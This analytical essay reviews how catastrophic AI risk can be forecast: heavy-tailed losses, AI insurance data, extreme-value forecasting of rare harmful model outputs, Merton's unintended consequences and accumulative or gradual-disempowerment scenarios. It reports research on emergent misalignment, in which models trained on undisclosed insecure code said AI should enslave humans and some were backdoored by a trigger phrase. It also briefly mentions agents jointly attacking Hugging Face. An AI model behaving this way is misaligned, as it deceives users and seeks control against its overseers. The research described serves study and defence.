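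Suppose a fixed share of any disturbance remains after each day. If that share is 50 percent, 3 percent of the disturbance is left after five days. If it is 90 percent, 59 percent is left, and new disturbances pile up on old ones. The system's state then varies more widely, and each day's state is more like the previous day's. An observer can measure both changes without knowing how the system works, which makes these measurements attractive for systems too complex to model.

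The ecologist Stephen Carpenter and colleagues tested the idea on a whole lake in *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011). They gradually added predatory fish and compared the lake with a similar one they left alone. Warning signs appeared more than a year before the food web had finished changing. But the researchers knew which lake to watch because they were causing the change themselves.

Outside such experiments, false alarms are a serious problem. A system also varies more widely when disturbances get bigger, even if it is no closer to a threshold. Testing signals only on famous collapses makes them look more reliable than they are. In *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (2012), Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings simulated systems that were not approaching a threshold and picked out the ones that had collapsed by chance. Those systems often showed the supposed warning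 signs beforehand.

This problem is worse when collapse is rare. If 10 of 1,000 systems are heading for collapse, a test that catches 8 of them and wrongly flags 10 percent of the others will give 8 correct alarms and 99 false ones. The signals can also fail to appear before a collapse. A shock large enough to ruin all ten banks in the earlier example could hit while every bank was recovering normally from small losses.

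To detect slower recovery, an observer needs a long record of a system under fairly steady conditions. A lake can provide such a record, but when an AI company replaces its models every few months, it would be hard to tell whether a change in how its systems fluctuate came from an approaching threshold or the new model.

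## Losses dominated by rare, very large events

Car insurers can use past claims to forecast their losses in an average year, without knowing when any accident will happen, because no single claim matters much to the total. The same method fails for a system's collapses when losses have a heavy tail, because the average then depends largely on events too rare to appear in most records.

### The tail exponent

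The standard example of a heavy tail is the Pareto distribution. If the smallest loss is m, the probability that a loss exceeds x is

(m/x)^a.

The number a is the tail exponent, and a smaller exponent means a heavier tail. If a is greater than 1, the mean loss is a/(a − 1) times the minimum. If a is 1 or less, the mean is infinite, so the average of past losses does not converge to a finite value as the record grows. When the mean is finite, the largest 1 percent of losses account for 0.01^(1 − 1/a) of the total.

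| Tail exponent | Mean loss, if the minimum is 1 | Chance that a loss exceeds 10 | Share of the total from the largest 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.1% | 5% |
| 1.5 | 3 | 3% | 22% |
| 1.1 | 11 | 8% | 66% |

Suppose the exponent is 1.1 and the smallest loss is $1 million, so the true mean is $11 million. Half of that mean comes from losses above $1.024 billion, and only 1 loss in 2,048 is that large. A record of 100 losses has a 95 percent chance of containing none of them, and the average loss in such records is about $5.5 million, half the true mean. The other 5 percent of records overestimate the mean, because a single loss of that size adds more than $10 million to an average over 100 losses. The errors cancel out across all records, but a forecaster has only one record, and its average is probably too low.

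This supports the claim that simple forecasts err in a known direction, but only for forecasters who average a short record. Those who estimate the exponent instead can err in either direction. An estimate of 1.2 instead of 1.1 gives a mean of $6 million, and an estimate of 1.05 gives $21 million.

### Taleb's case against single numbers

Nassim Taleb, a former options trader who writes about rare events, thinks people should not forecast such variables with a single number. Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020) argued this in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, after many research groups had published single estimates of its course. They consider a variable with an exponent of 1 or less impossible to forecast, because it has no finite mean for the average of the data to converge to. Between 1 and 2, the average converges so slowly that there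 is often too little data. As a cautious rule of thumb, they don't forecast any variable with an exponent below 2.5. With an exponent of about 1.13, they say, it would take 10^14 observations to estimate the mean as reliably as 30 observations of a bell-shaped variable.

Cirillo's section of *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of the field, gives the same thresholds. It adds that even a huge sample can mislead for operational losses, which organisations suffer when their systems, procedures or staff fail. These losses resemble AI failures more closely than pandemics do. But Cirillo helped write both works, so the second isn't independent support for the first.

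Taleb and colleagues cite an estimate that the Pareto exponent for pandemic deaths is below 1. That would make the mean infinite if deaths had no upper limit, but a pandemic can't kill more people than exist. Suppose the smallest pandemic kills 1,000 people, the exponent is 0.5, and any pandemic that would exceed 8 billion deaths kills everyone. The mean is then about 5.7 million deaths, and half of it comes from the 1 pandemic in 2,800 that kills everyone and so can't appear in any historical record. This figure assumes that the Pareto formula still holds near extinction, and past pandemics give little evidence about whether it does.

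Cascades can produce heavy tails, and so can ordinary uncertainty about growth rates. Suppose an outbreak grows for ten weeks at either 10 or 30 percent a week, with equal probability. It reaches either 2.6 or 13.8 times its original size, for an average of 8.2. A forecaster who used the average rate of 20 percent would expect only 6.2. Taleb and colleagues point out that if the growth rate follows an exponential distribution, which has a thin tail, the final size has a heavy Pareto tail.

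They think the exponent is much easier to estimate than the mean, so they don't conclude that heavy-tailed risks are unknowable. They approve of the Dutch practice of building dykes for extreme sea levels, including some higher than any on record. Engineers estimate these levels by extending the tail of past measurements.

Their criticism extends to forecasting tournaments, in which people compete to give accurate probabilities for yes-or-no questions. Two forecasters might agree on a 1 percent chance of a loss above $1 billion. Losses above that level average $1.5 billion if the exponent is 3 and $11 billion if it is 1.1. An insurer needs to know which average applies and can't work it out from the 1 percent probability.

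Philip Tetlock, a psychologist known for his research on such tournaments, replied with two colleagues in *False Dichotomy Alert* (Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, 2022). They denied that the tournaments had ever aimed to measure tails in this way. They saw no conflict between improving probability estimates and making people more aware of systemic risk, and argued that answers to yes-or-no questions can provide information about tails.

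In principle, forecasters can estimate the exponent of a power law for losses by answering the same question for several sizes of loss. If they give a 1 percent chance to a loss above $1 billion and a 0.08 percent chance to one above $10 billion, the exponent is about 1.1 and the mean loss is finite. But if their second answer were 0.1 percent, the exponent would be 1 and the mean infinite. The forecasters would have to distinguish 8 chances in 10,000 from 10, and they will rarely have evidence that precise. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) accepted in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk, partly because forecasters learn so slowly whether they were right.

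Taleb's objection has less force against forecasts like Carlsmith's. Carlsmith estimated the probability of a single event, the permanent loss of human power by 2070, and a probability lies between 0 and 1 however heavy the tail of losses is. Taleb and colleagues write that the chance of exceeding a given level can be easier to estimate when the mean is harder to estimate. A heavy tail would undermine an estimate of the average damage from AI, or a probability of catastrophe derived from the average of past losses, but Carlsmith made neither kind of estimate.

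### When the expected loss is infinite

The economist Martin Weitzman presented a "dismal theorem" in a 2009 paper on climate change. It gives conditions under which the expected benefit of protecting against a catastrophe is infinite, so comparing costs and benefits gives no usable answer.

One condition is a heavy tail, which Weitzman thought would follow from a shortage of data. Even when a quantity follows a bell curve, which has a thin tail, a forecaster who doesn't know the curve's spread should use a distribution with a heavy tail. If the mean and standard deviation are known, the chance of a value more than five standard deviations above the mean is about 1 in 3.5 million. If both have to be estimated from five observations, the chance of a value more than five estimated standard deviations above the estimated mean is about 1 in 200, under standard assumptions.

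The other condition concerns how much money is worth to people who have lost nearly everything. In one common economic formula, an extra dollar is worth 100 times as much when consumption falls to a tenth of its present level, and 10,000 times as much when it falls to a hundredth. Suppose the chance of a fall to a tenth is 1 in 1,000, the chance of a fall to a hundredth is 1 in 10,000, and so on. Multiplying each probability by the value of an extra dollar gives 0.1, 1, 10 and so on, so the total grows without limit. By this calculation, society should sacrifice almost anything today to have slightly more in the worst cases. If each further fall were a thousand times less likely instead of ten times, the terms would be 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on, and their total would be only about 0.11.

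William Nordhaus, another economist who studied climate change, objected that the theorem requires both conditions in an extreme form. The tail has to stay heavy all the way down to zero consumption, and the value of an extra dollar has to rise without limit as consumption approaches zero. He thought people don't behave as if the second condition were true, because they don't spend unlimited amounts to remove tiny risks of extinction, such as asteroid strikes.

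In the example, the total is finite if consumption can't fall below some floor. With a floor at a thousandth of the present level, the total is 11.1. Nordhaus is therefore right that the infinite answer depends on debatable assumptions, but the finite answer does too. Raising the floor to a hundredth cuts the total to 1.1, and nobody has good evidence about where the floor is. The theorem concerns how much it is worth paying for protection against a catastrophe, and gives no reason to think that one is likely.

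### What is known about losses from AI

One premise of the case against simple forecasts is that losses in systems such as AI are heavy-tailed. To test this premise, researchers would need to know the size of many losses, in dollars, deaths or some other unit, because the tail exponent describes how much rarer losses become with each doubling in size.

The AI Incident Tracker at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) ranks incidents by severity for each of ten kinds of harm, but its ratings don't show whether a severe incident was twice as bad as a moderate one or a thousand times as bad. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) analysed the 1,498 incidents in the tracker in June 2026 and found that severity was most concentrated for environmental, infrastructure, property, physical and democracy-related harms. A heavy tail could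 produce this pattern, but so could a large number of incidents that did no harm of that kind.

Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, suggests borrowing data from similar technologies. To model an AI-driven robot in a warehouse, an analyst could start with the known working times of ordinary robots and add a small probability of an extreme failure whose size is drawn from a heavy-tailed distribution. Until there are enough data, experts would choose that probability and the weight of the tail by judgement. Because the experts assume the heavy tail, this method can show how much one would matter but isn't evidence that one exists.

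Insurers have a strong reason to learn how large AI losses can be. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) examines whether insurers can cover AI agents. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which stands to gain if more businesses buy such insurance. The company's index of AI incidents grew by about 100 percent a year from 2023 to 2025, while its index of AI use grew by about 350 percent a year. Incidents per unit of use therefore fell in two years to about a fifth of their starting level, or (2/4.5)². Trout and colleagues warn that the data are too noisy and cover too short a period to support strong conclusions.

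They also think the worst incidents are getting worse. Their first example is an airline chatbot that invented a refund policy in 2022. By 2025, a solar company was suing Google over false statements in its AI search results, which had allegedly cost the company tens of millions of dollars in contracts.

A few striking cases are weak evidence of a distribution's shape. The largest of 1,000 losses will usually be bigger than the largest of 100, even if the risk hasn't changed. The amount claimed in a lawsuit may also exceed the real loss. Trout and colleagues write only that losses "could become heavy-tailed" if people make little effort to control the extremes. The heavy tail in AI losses is so far an assumption, because neither the incident ratings nor the insurance study measures it. All the losses they describe are far below the scale of a whole society.

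One faulty AI model could plausibly cause many insurance claims at once, because three companies supply the models for more than 80 percent of deployments, according to Trout and colleagues. Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies, each with a 1 percent chance of a $1 million claim. Its expected loss is $10 million whether or not the claims share a cause. But if one faulty model would trigger all the claims together, the insurer has a 1 percent chance of owing $1 billion.

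Insurers currently deal with correlated AI losses by excluding some common causes, such as a large outage at the company that supplies the model, and by keeping policy limits low, in the tens of millions of dollars. Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to offer limited cover for AI catastrophes that cost less than $50 billion and almost none for larger ones, where most of the money would have to come from governments.

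Low policy limits protect insurers, but they could also hide the size of the largest losses. If a policy pays at most $20 million, the payment record would be the same whether the loss was $20 million or $20 billion. To estimate the tail exponent, insurers would need to record the full loss, including the part they didn't cover.

Trout and colleagues are hopeful because insurers have judged the risks of a new technology well in the past. In the 1970s, insurers estimated that a serious nuclear incident would happen about once in every 400 years of operating a reactor, and a later study found that this was the right order of magnitude. A government report from the same period estimated once in 20,000 years. The insurers' success shows that experts can sometimes forecast with little data how *often* rare incidents happen, but the exponent depends on how large the incidents are.

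### When a threshold produces a heavy tail

Without loss data, a theorist can try to derive a heavy tail from the way AI systems might fail. In *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), Perrier imagines a system that causes no loss until a randomly varying quantity crosses a threshold, at which point the system jumps to a harmful state. The quantity might be the computing power used in training or the intensity of attacks on the system's safeguards.

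Whether the losses have a Pareto tail depends on how they grow beyond the threshold and how often the quantity goes far past it. Suppose the loss equals the square of the distance past the threshold, so a loss above 10,000 requires a distance above 100. In this version of the model, the losses have a Pareto tail only if the quantity already had one. If the distance has a Pareto tail with an exponent of 3, the losses have one with an exponent of 1.5. If the distance follows an exponential distribution, the losses have a finite mean and no Pareto tail, and if the distance has a maximum, the loss does too.

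In another version, the quantity can vary in an ordinary way, but the loss has to be largest right at the threshold. Suppose the loss is 1 divided by the distance past the threshold. A loss above 1,000 requires the quantity to land within 0.001 of the threshold, and a loss above a million requires it to land within 0.000001. The second interval is a thousand times narrower, so the quantity is about a thousand times less likely to land there, which gives an exponent of 1. But it is hard to think of an AI failure that does almost unlimited damage when a system barely crosses a threshold and much less when it goes well past it.

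Perrier's theorem mixes the two versions. It assumes that the distance shrinks to zero as the loss grows, which is true only in the second version, but uses a formula in which the distance grows with the loss, which is true only in the first. Perrier also doesn't say what the quantity would be in a real AI system. The model is useful mainly because it shows that a sudden jump to a harmful state isn't enough to produce a heavy tail.

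### Forecasting a language model's worst response

For language models, researchers can generate the data they need by asking a model many questions. Companies usually test a model on hundreds or thousands of queries before release, while users may send it billions, so even a very rare failure will probably happen after release.

Suppose each query produces a result that testers can score for harm, and F(t) is the probability that a single score is no higher than t. If the queries are independent, the probability that the worst of n scores exceeds t is

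1 − F(t)^n.

For a behaviour that occurs once in a million queries, F(t) is 0.999999. The chance of seeing it at least once is 0.1 percent in a thousand queries and 99.995 percent in ten million, where it will appear ten times on average.

The calculation is easy when the failure rate is known, but the rate can't be determined from tests that find no failures. A model that fails on 0.3 percent of queries has a 5 percent chance of showing no failures in 1,000 tests, and it would then fail about 30,000 times in ten million queries. A model that never fails could produce the same test result.

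*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to get more information from tests that produce no failures. A model's answers to the same query can vary, so it may occasionally give a harmful answer to a query it usually refuses. The researchers estimate the probability of a harmful answer for each test query and look at how it rises among the most dangerous ones. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest of many observations, suggests that the highest values should lie near a straight line on a suitable scale. They fit a line to the ten highest and extend it to larger numbers of queries.

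Suppose the most dangerous of 100 queries has a 10^-8 chance of getting a harmful answer, and the most dangerous of 1,000 has a 10^-4 chance. In this method, the logarithm of the probability is divided by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Here it halves, from −8 to −4, so the forecast is 10^-2 for 10,000 queries and 10^-1 for 100,000. A tester who had seen only refusals could predict that some query among the 100,000 would get a harmful answer one time in ten.

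Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across a wider range of settings, 72 percent were that close, but the average error was a factor of about 50 (1.7 orders of magnitude) because some forecasts missed by much more than a factor of ten. The method's forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the test queries instead of only the most dangerous.

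In most of these tests, the researchers measured the chance of one particular sentence or keyword, because estimating the chance of any harmful answer takes many repeated samples. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method that generally needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling. The method alters the model's internal activity to create an unsafe version that often gives harmful answers, then corrects for the change. If the unsafe version gives a certain harmful answer half the time, and the original is 5,000 times less likely to give it, that answer contributes 0.5/5,000, or 1 in 10,000, to the original's risk. At that rate, 500 ordinary samples would probably include no harmful answers, but the new method could estimate risks of about this size from 500 samples.

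They also asked five small models 313 harmful questions. When asked each question once, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6 percent of them. When asked 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 percent. For Olmo-3-7B, the figure rose from 0.3 to 18 percent. An automated judge decided which answers were harmful, and even rare mistakes could matter over so many attempts. If the judge wrongly flagged 1 harmless answer in 10,000, 63 percent of questions would appear to get at least one harmful answer. Olmo's 18 percent suggests that the judge makes such mistakes much less often than that, unless its mistakes depend heavily on the model.

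All these forecasts assume that the test queries come from the same distribution as later queries. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may adapt to the model and people may find new uses for it. Angell and colleagues found that even innocent rewording could change a query's risk by several orders of magnitude, but they report that estimates for a set of test queries can still predict the worst case among new ones.

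Even when test queries and later queries come from the same distribution, the forecast can be too low because the test missed a rare kind of query. Suppose 1 query in 100,000 is of a kind that nearly always causes a failure. A test of 1,000 queries has a 99 percent chance of including none of them, while ten million later queries would include about 100. If the test includes none, the line fitted to it describes only the ordinary queries, and the forecast will be too low. It will also be too low if the tail beyond the test is heavier than the line implies.

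*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) tested the method on real user prompts marked as toxic. It forecast the highest probability that a model's response would begin with an offensive word, and the forecast was too low for all eleven models tested. In one example, chosen for its large error, a forecast from 250 prompts of the highest probability among 2,050 others was too low by a factor of about 60.

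One solution is to change the model instead of the forecasting method. Researchers repeatedly divide the training tasks into a small test set and a larger set that stands in for real use, and train the model so that the forecast based on the test set matches the worst results in the larger set. This cut the squared error of the forecasts by factors of 14 to 60 in two artificial settings, a game in which a model has to keep a password secret and a simulated maze with rare traps. The model still has to encounter the rare kind of task during training, so the method doesn't help with dangers missing from the training tasks.

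Jones and colleagues checked their forecasts on at most a thousand times as many queries as they had used to make them. A company forecasting from a thousand tests to a billion queries would have to extrapolate by a factor of a million. Jones and colleagues also treat queries as independent, which is reasonable when strangers ask unrelated questions but not when agents share what they learn. In the attack on Hugging Face, one agent's discovery led hundreds of others to join in, so the chance that any one of them would attack depended on what the others had already done.

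## Unintended consequences and gradual accumulation

Attackers who adapt to an AI model's safeguards can spoil a forecast based on earlier tests, because the tests recorded how people behaved before they adapted. The American sociologist Robert Merton described a more general version of this problem in *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action* (1936), where he gave five reasons why deliberate actions so often have results that nobody foresaw.

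1. People may not know enough. Around 1930, chemists developed chlorofluorocarbons as safe gases for refrigerators, and nobody realised until the 1970s that these gases could destroy the ozone layer.
2. They may reason badly, often by repeating what worked before. The operators at Three Mile Island cut back the emergency water because that was the right response to an overfull reactor.
3. They may want the immediate result so much that they look no further. A town short of water can drill deeper wells every summer without asking what will happen when the groundwater runs out.
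4. Their values may demand an action whatever it leads to. Merton's example was the Protestants who worked hard and spent little as a religious duty. They grew rich, and their wealth weakened the self-denial that had produced it.
5. A public prediction may change the behaviour it describes. Merton thought that Marx's prediction of growing misery among workers had encouraged them to organise, which helped to prevent the misery.

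Merton's category of ignorance includes cases where so many forces interact that nobody could work out the result. This is close to the modern claim about complex systems, but it is only part of one of his five reasons for unintended consequences. Better training might have saved the reactor, and the town could have asked a geologist. A long list of failed plans is therefore weak evidence that outcomes are unpredictable, unless someone has first removed the plans that failed for reasons other than complexity.

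### Side effects that people foresaw

The list also needs checking for consequences that were unintended but anticipated. Frank de Zwart, a political scientist, pointed out in 2015 that social scientists had come to treat "unintended" and "unanticipated" as synonyms, partly because Merton did so in his later work. But a doctor who prescribes a drug usually anticipates its side effects without intending them, and weighs them against the benefits.

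Governments also go ahead with policies whose harms they foresee. In 2010, China recorded 118 births of boys for every 100 of girls, compared with about 105 in most countries. Many families wanted a son and used the one birth they were permitted under the one-child policy to have one. Officials seem to have expected this imbalance, though researchers often call it an unintended consequence of the policy. The government told rural party workers to teach people that daughters were as good as sons, and it stopped scholars from studying the problem.

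A harm that decision-makers foresaw and accepted is not evidence that forecasting fails. It is easy to mistake for an unforeseen one, because leaders escape some of the blame by saying that nobody could have known.

### Predictions that change what they predict

Merton's fifth reason, that a public prediction can change the outcome it predicts, is the most awkward for forecasters because more knowledge of the present doesn't remove it. Suppose the chance of some AI catastrophe is 20 percent if nobody publishes a forecast, and each percentage point in a published forecast prompts enough precaution to cut that chance by half a point. A forecaster who publishes 20 percent then lowers the chance to 10 percent, which makes the forecast wrong.

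But a forecaster who understands the reaction can allow for it. Publishing a forecast of 13.3 percent cuts the chance by 6.7 points, from 20 percent to 13.3 percent, so the forecast is correct. Herbert Simon showed in 1954 that an election forecast can always allow for voters' reactions in this way if the reactions change smoothly with the published number. If they jump, there may be no correct forecast to publish. Suppose governments ignore any forecast below 10 percent and respond to any forecast of 10 percent or more by cutting the chance to 2 percent. Then any forecast below 10 percent is too low, because the chance stays at 20 percent, and any other forecast is too high.

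Merton later described predictions that make themselves true. If enough depositors believe a false rumour that their bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. A warning that a rival country will soon build dangerous AI could work the same way if it persuaded a government to build such AI first.

Reactions can also make an outcome easier to predict. During parts of the COVID-19 pandemic, people seem to have become more careful when cases rose and less careful when they fell. This tended to keep R, the average number of people each patient infected, close to 1. New rules then had less effect than their designers hoped, but a prediction that R would stay near 1 would have been fairly accurate.

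### Rules that move the harm

Many governments regulate AI by sorting systems into levels of risk and applying stricter rules to the higher levels, as the European Union does. Paz (2025) argues in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* that this approach often fails because companies adapt to the categories, which moves the harm elsewhere.

His main illustration is a rule against discrimination in hiring and similar decisions. The regulator classes AI systems that make such decisions as high-risk and requires human oversight and audits for bias. Companies respond by dividing each decision among several smaller systems, such as a filter, a recommender and a final review, none of which counts as high-risk. Each system passes its checks, but together they still discriminate. The people meant to oversee the process see only the candidates that the filter lets through. Small companies that can't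 afford the paperwork leave the market.

Small biases can accumulate across the stages of a selection process. Suppose each of four stages passes women at 95 percent of the rate of equally qualified men, and auditors tolerate a gap of up to 10 percent. Each stage is acceptable, but the whole process passes women at only 0.95^4, or 81 percent, of the rate for men. An auditor who checked each stage separately would miss the problem, but could find it with a very simple model that multiplies the four rates together.

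Paz says this pattern has appeared repeatedly, but his paper offers only this scenario, with no data or real cases. He also claims that conventional risk models can't anticipate such failures, yet he calls the displacement of harm "a predictable failure mode". If it is predictable, a regulator can write the rule to cover the whole decision.

The amount of displacement also matters. If a rule prevents 40 cases of discrimination and 10 of them reappear elsewhere, it has still prevented 30. Criminologists have studied a similar concern among police and shopkeepers, that stopping crime in one place only moves it to another. In 2009, Rob Guerette and Kate Bowers reviewed 102 evaluations of crime prevention projects. They found signs of displacement in about a quarter of the comparisons, and crime had fallen in nearby places about as often. Companies with lawyers may adapt better than burglars,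 but the result is a reason not to assume that harm always moves.

### Safety work with indirect effects

Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside applied ideas about complex systems to AI safety research in 2022. They thought that researchers and funders too often demanded a short, direct story about how a project would prevent catastrophe. In a complex system, they argued, much of the benefit comes from general conditions, above all safety culture, the attitude to safety within an organisation or field. Not every smoker gets cancer, but persuading people to stop smoking reliably reduces cancer rates. Similarly, a better safety culture might prevent disasters that nobody could identify in advance.

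Work on those conditions can backfire. Hendrycks and Woodside warned that clumsy public campaigns could turn AI researchers against safety, and that repeated false alarms could make people stop listening. They wanted the field to spread its efforts, both because of these risks and because the factors that make AI safe may multiply one another's effects. If safety were the product of four factors, each at 0.5, it would be about 0.06. Raising one factor to 1 would increase safety to 0.125, while spreading the same improvement equally would raise each factor to 0.625 and safety to about 0.15.

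It is hard to show that a good safety culture prevents catastrophe, because nobody can compare a thousand worlds that have one to a thousand that don't, as doctors can compare cancer rates between groups of people. Hendrycks and Woodside suggested relying on whatever has helped in other dangerous industries. That is sensible, but people can still defend almost any project by claiming that it has indirect benefits. Hendrycks and Woodside acknowledged that research without a direct link to its goal can drift away from it.

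They also expected some AI system failures to come as a surprise, because one can rarely tell from a complex system's structure how it will fail. Researchers found a good example three years later.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Jan Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that training an AI model to do one bad thing could make it behave badly in many other ways. They called this emergent misalignment. Here "emergent" refers to behaviour absent from the training examples, not to abilities that appear suddenly as models grow.

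Researchers took models that had learned to be helpful and harmless, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, and trained them further on about 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with a program and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw without mentioning the flaw. They then asked the models about other subjects. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), when a researcher asked for three philosophical thoughts, one of them was that AI should enslave humans.

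After being trained on insecure code, GPT-4o misbehaved in about 20 percent of its answers to eight questions that the researchers had selected, none of them about code. Kowatek's *Researchers puzzled by AI that praises Nazis after training on insecure code* repeats the 20 percent figure. On a wider set of questions that the researchers had fixed in advance, the figure was about 6 percent. The original GPT-4o almost never gave such answers.

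*Follow the Gradient* (2026) explains that models trained on secure code did not become misaligned in this way, and neither did models trained on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching. Flaws in the code were therefore not enough on their own, and the assistant's apparent deception of the user seems to have mattered. In another experiment, the models saw insecure code only after a trigger phrase and became broadly misaligned only when the phrase was present, so a tester who didn't know the phrase would have found nothing wrong.

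*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) calls the original result surprising, and evidence collected before publication supports this without relying on people's memories. Owain Evans, who led the research group, reported that the group had shown other researchers a long list of possible experimental results, including the real ones, and asked how surprising each would be. The researchers found the real results highly surprising. Someone who inspected the training data and expected only bad code from the model would have underestimated the harm, though all of it took place in a laboratory.

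Researchers soon produced similar effects with other narrow training data, including reckless advice about extreme sports, so forecasters can now expect that training a model on one kind of bad behaviour may produce others. Researchers still disagree about why this happens. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* proposes that the new training erodes the model's earlier safety training. *Follow the Gradient* cites work that found patterns of activity inside models that resemble a misaligned character. These patterns predict the bad behaviour, and researchers can use them to increase or reduce it.

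How a model will misbehave is also hard to predict. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that models trained on insecure code tend to seek control and violate privacy, while those trained on incorrect advice tend to recommend harmful things directly. A forecaster relying only on the general pattern would miss this difference.

### Many small harms

In emergent misalignment, one action has an unexpectedly broad effect. Large harm could also come from many actions that each have a small effect. Kasirzadeh thinks AI could cause an existential catastrophe this way, without any system powerful enough to take over the world. She calls this type of catastrophe accumulative, as opposed to decisive. Damage builds up for years until a shock that society might once have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

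She illustrates the accumulative type with a scenario set in 2040.

1. Faked videos and propaganda tailored to each person spread so widely that rational public debate becomes nearly impossible.
2. Criminals break into household devices and use them to attack power grids and communications. Small laboratories use AI to develop more dangerous pathogens.
3. Governments use AI to watch their citizens, who censor themselves and lose trust in institutions.
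4. Automation eliminates nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025. The richest 0.1 percent own over 70 percent of the world's wealth, and the world economy splits into an American and a Chinese bloc.
5. An AI-driven cyberattack then blacks out power grids across three continents.
6. Markets crash and riots break out. Years of disinformation have set people against one another, and errors in AI systems disrupt hospitals and communications.
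7. Governments are too busy with crises at home to cooperate. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and civilisation may never recover.

The first four developments take place side by side over many years, and the rest follow quickly. Kasirzadeh writes that a modest disturbance could bring down a fragile society, but the shock that starts the collapse in this scenario is a simultaneous blackout on three continents, which would be a disaster even for a healthy society. The scenario therefore doesn't show how much of the danger comes from the earlier damage.

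To separate the two, it helps to use the categories of hazard, vulnerability and exposure from Gideon Futerman's complex style of risk research. Here the hazard is the cyberattack, exposure is how much of society it can reach, and vulnerability is how badly it harms what it reaches. Suppose an attack of this kind has a 1 percent chance of happening each year, half of such attacks would black out most of the world, and 1 in 10 of those blackouts would lead to permanent collapse. The annual risk is

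0.01 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.0005,

or 1 in 2,000. Now suppose that society comes to depend more on connected devices and people trust their governments less, so the second figure rises to 0.8 and the third to 0.3. The risk becomes 0.0024, almost five times as high, although attacks are no more common. A forecaster who counted only attacks would miss the increase. One who used all three numbers would not, and their product is still a simple risk model.

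Kasirzadeh's argument also depends on how fast society repairs the damage. Suppose AI does one unit of damage to institutions each year, and each year people repair 10 percent of the accumulated damage. The total rises until repairs match new damage, at 10 units. If a collapse requires 15 units, it never happens. If people repair only 5 percent a year, the total rises towards 20 and reaches 15 after about 27 years.

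In this example, small harms eventually cause a collapse if the repair rate is below 6.7 percent, but can accumulate forever without causing one if it is higher. Kasirzadeh gives a reason to expect the rate to fall, since people who distrust one another and their institutions will find it harder to fix anything. But nobody has measured the damage or the repair rate, so it isn't possible to say whether society repairs damage fast enough to avoid a collapse.

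### Losing influence without a collapse

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, describes a slow catastrophe with a different mechanism. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. A government that treats its people very badly risks strikes, lost revenue and revolt.

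If AI can do this work more cheaply, people are needed less. A company that keeps its human workers may lose business to one that replaces them, and a country that slows the shift to AI may fall behind its rivals. As people lose influence in one area, it becomes harder for them to resist losing it in another. For example, voters might want to restrain companies run largely by AI, but a government that gets most of its taxes from those companies has a reason to protect them. People might eventually be unable to get even the resources they need to live.

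Markets and governments break down in Kasirzadeh's scenario, but in *Gradual Disempowerment* they may work better than ever by their own measures while doing less and less for people. That outcome does not require an AI system to malfunction or plan to take power, or a cyberattack to start a collapse. An observer who watched for slow recovery from shocks, as ecologists do, might see nothing wrong. It would be more useful to watch the share of income that goes to workers, or how much governments depend on taxing them.

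Competition could steadily push people out of economic and political life. This is a reason to think that catastrophe is more likely, but not that it is harder to predict, because a forecaster can predict the direction without knowing which jobs or institutions will be affected first. It is less clear whether the pressure would continue all the way to catastrophe.

### Whether society could recover

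Neither account identifies a point at which recovery becomes impossible. Kasirzadeh leaves the critical thresholds to later research, and *Gradual Disempowerment* gives no level of influence below which people could never regain control. Critics can fairly object that an existential catastrophe has to be permanent, and that a long series of bad developments is not necessarily permanent.

One reply is that a process can pass a point of no return even if nobody can say where it is. Fishing fleets took too many cod off Newfoundland for decades, and the stock collapsed around 1990. Canada banned most cod fishing there in 1992, but more than 30 years later the stock was still far below its former size. No single catch was decisive. So the missing threshold doesn't refute the accounts, but it is a serious gap for a forecaster, because biologists can count fish and estimate how fast they breed,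 while nobody has comparable figures for a society's ability to recover.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that her model is too complex to be useful for prediction. She replies that its complexity is an advantage, because it gives people a reason to monitor how harms combine and to look for early warnings. But people can detect an approaching threshold this way only if they know what to measure, and she accepts that the monitoring methods still need to be developed.

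A second objection is that societies adapt, since earlier civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is much more tightly connected, citing COVID-19, which began in one region and soon disrupted economies everywhere. But the pandemic is also an example of recovery, because scientists developed vaccines within a year and most large economies regained their earlier output within about two years.

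Kulveit and colleagues have a stronger reply, because they explain why adaptation might stop working. During the Industrial Revolution, many British workers endured decades of low wages and dangerous factories before they won better conditions. They could strike because factory owners needed them, and their usefulness helped them win the vote. If AI did the work, a strike would achieve little. The record of adaptation comes from societies that needed most of their people, so it may be a poor reference class for a society that doesn't.

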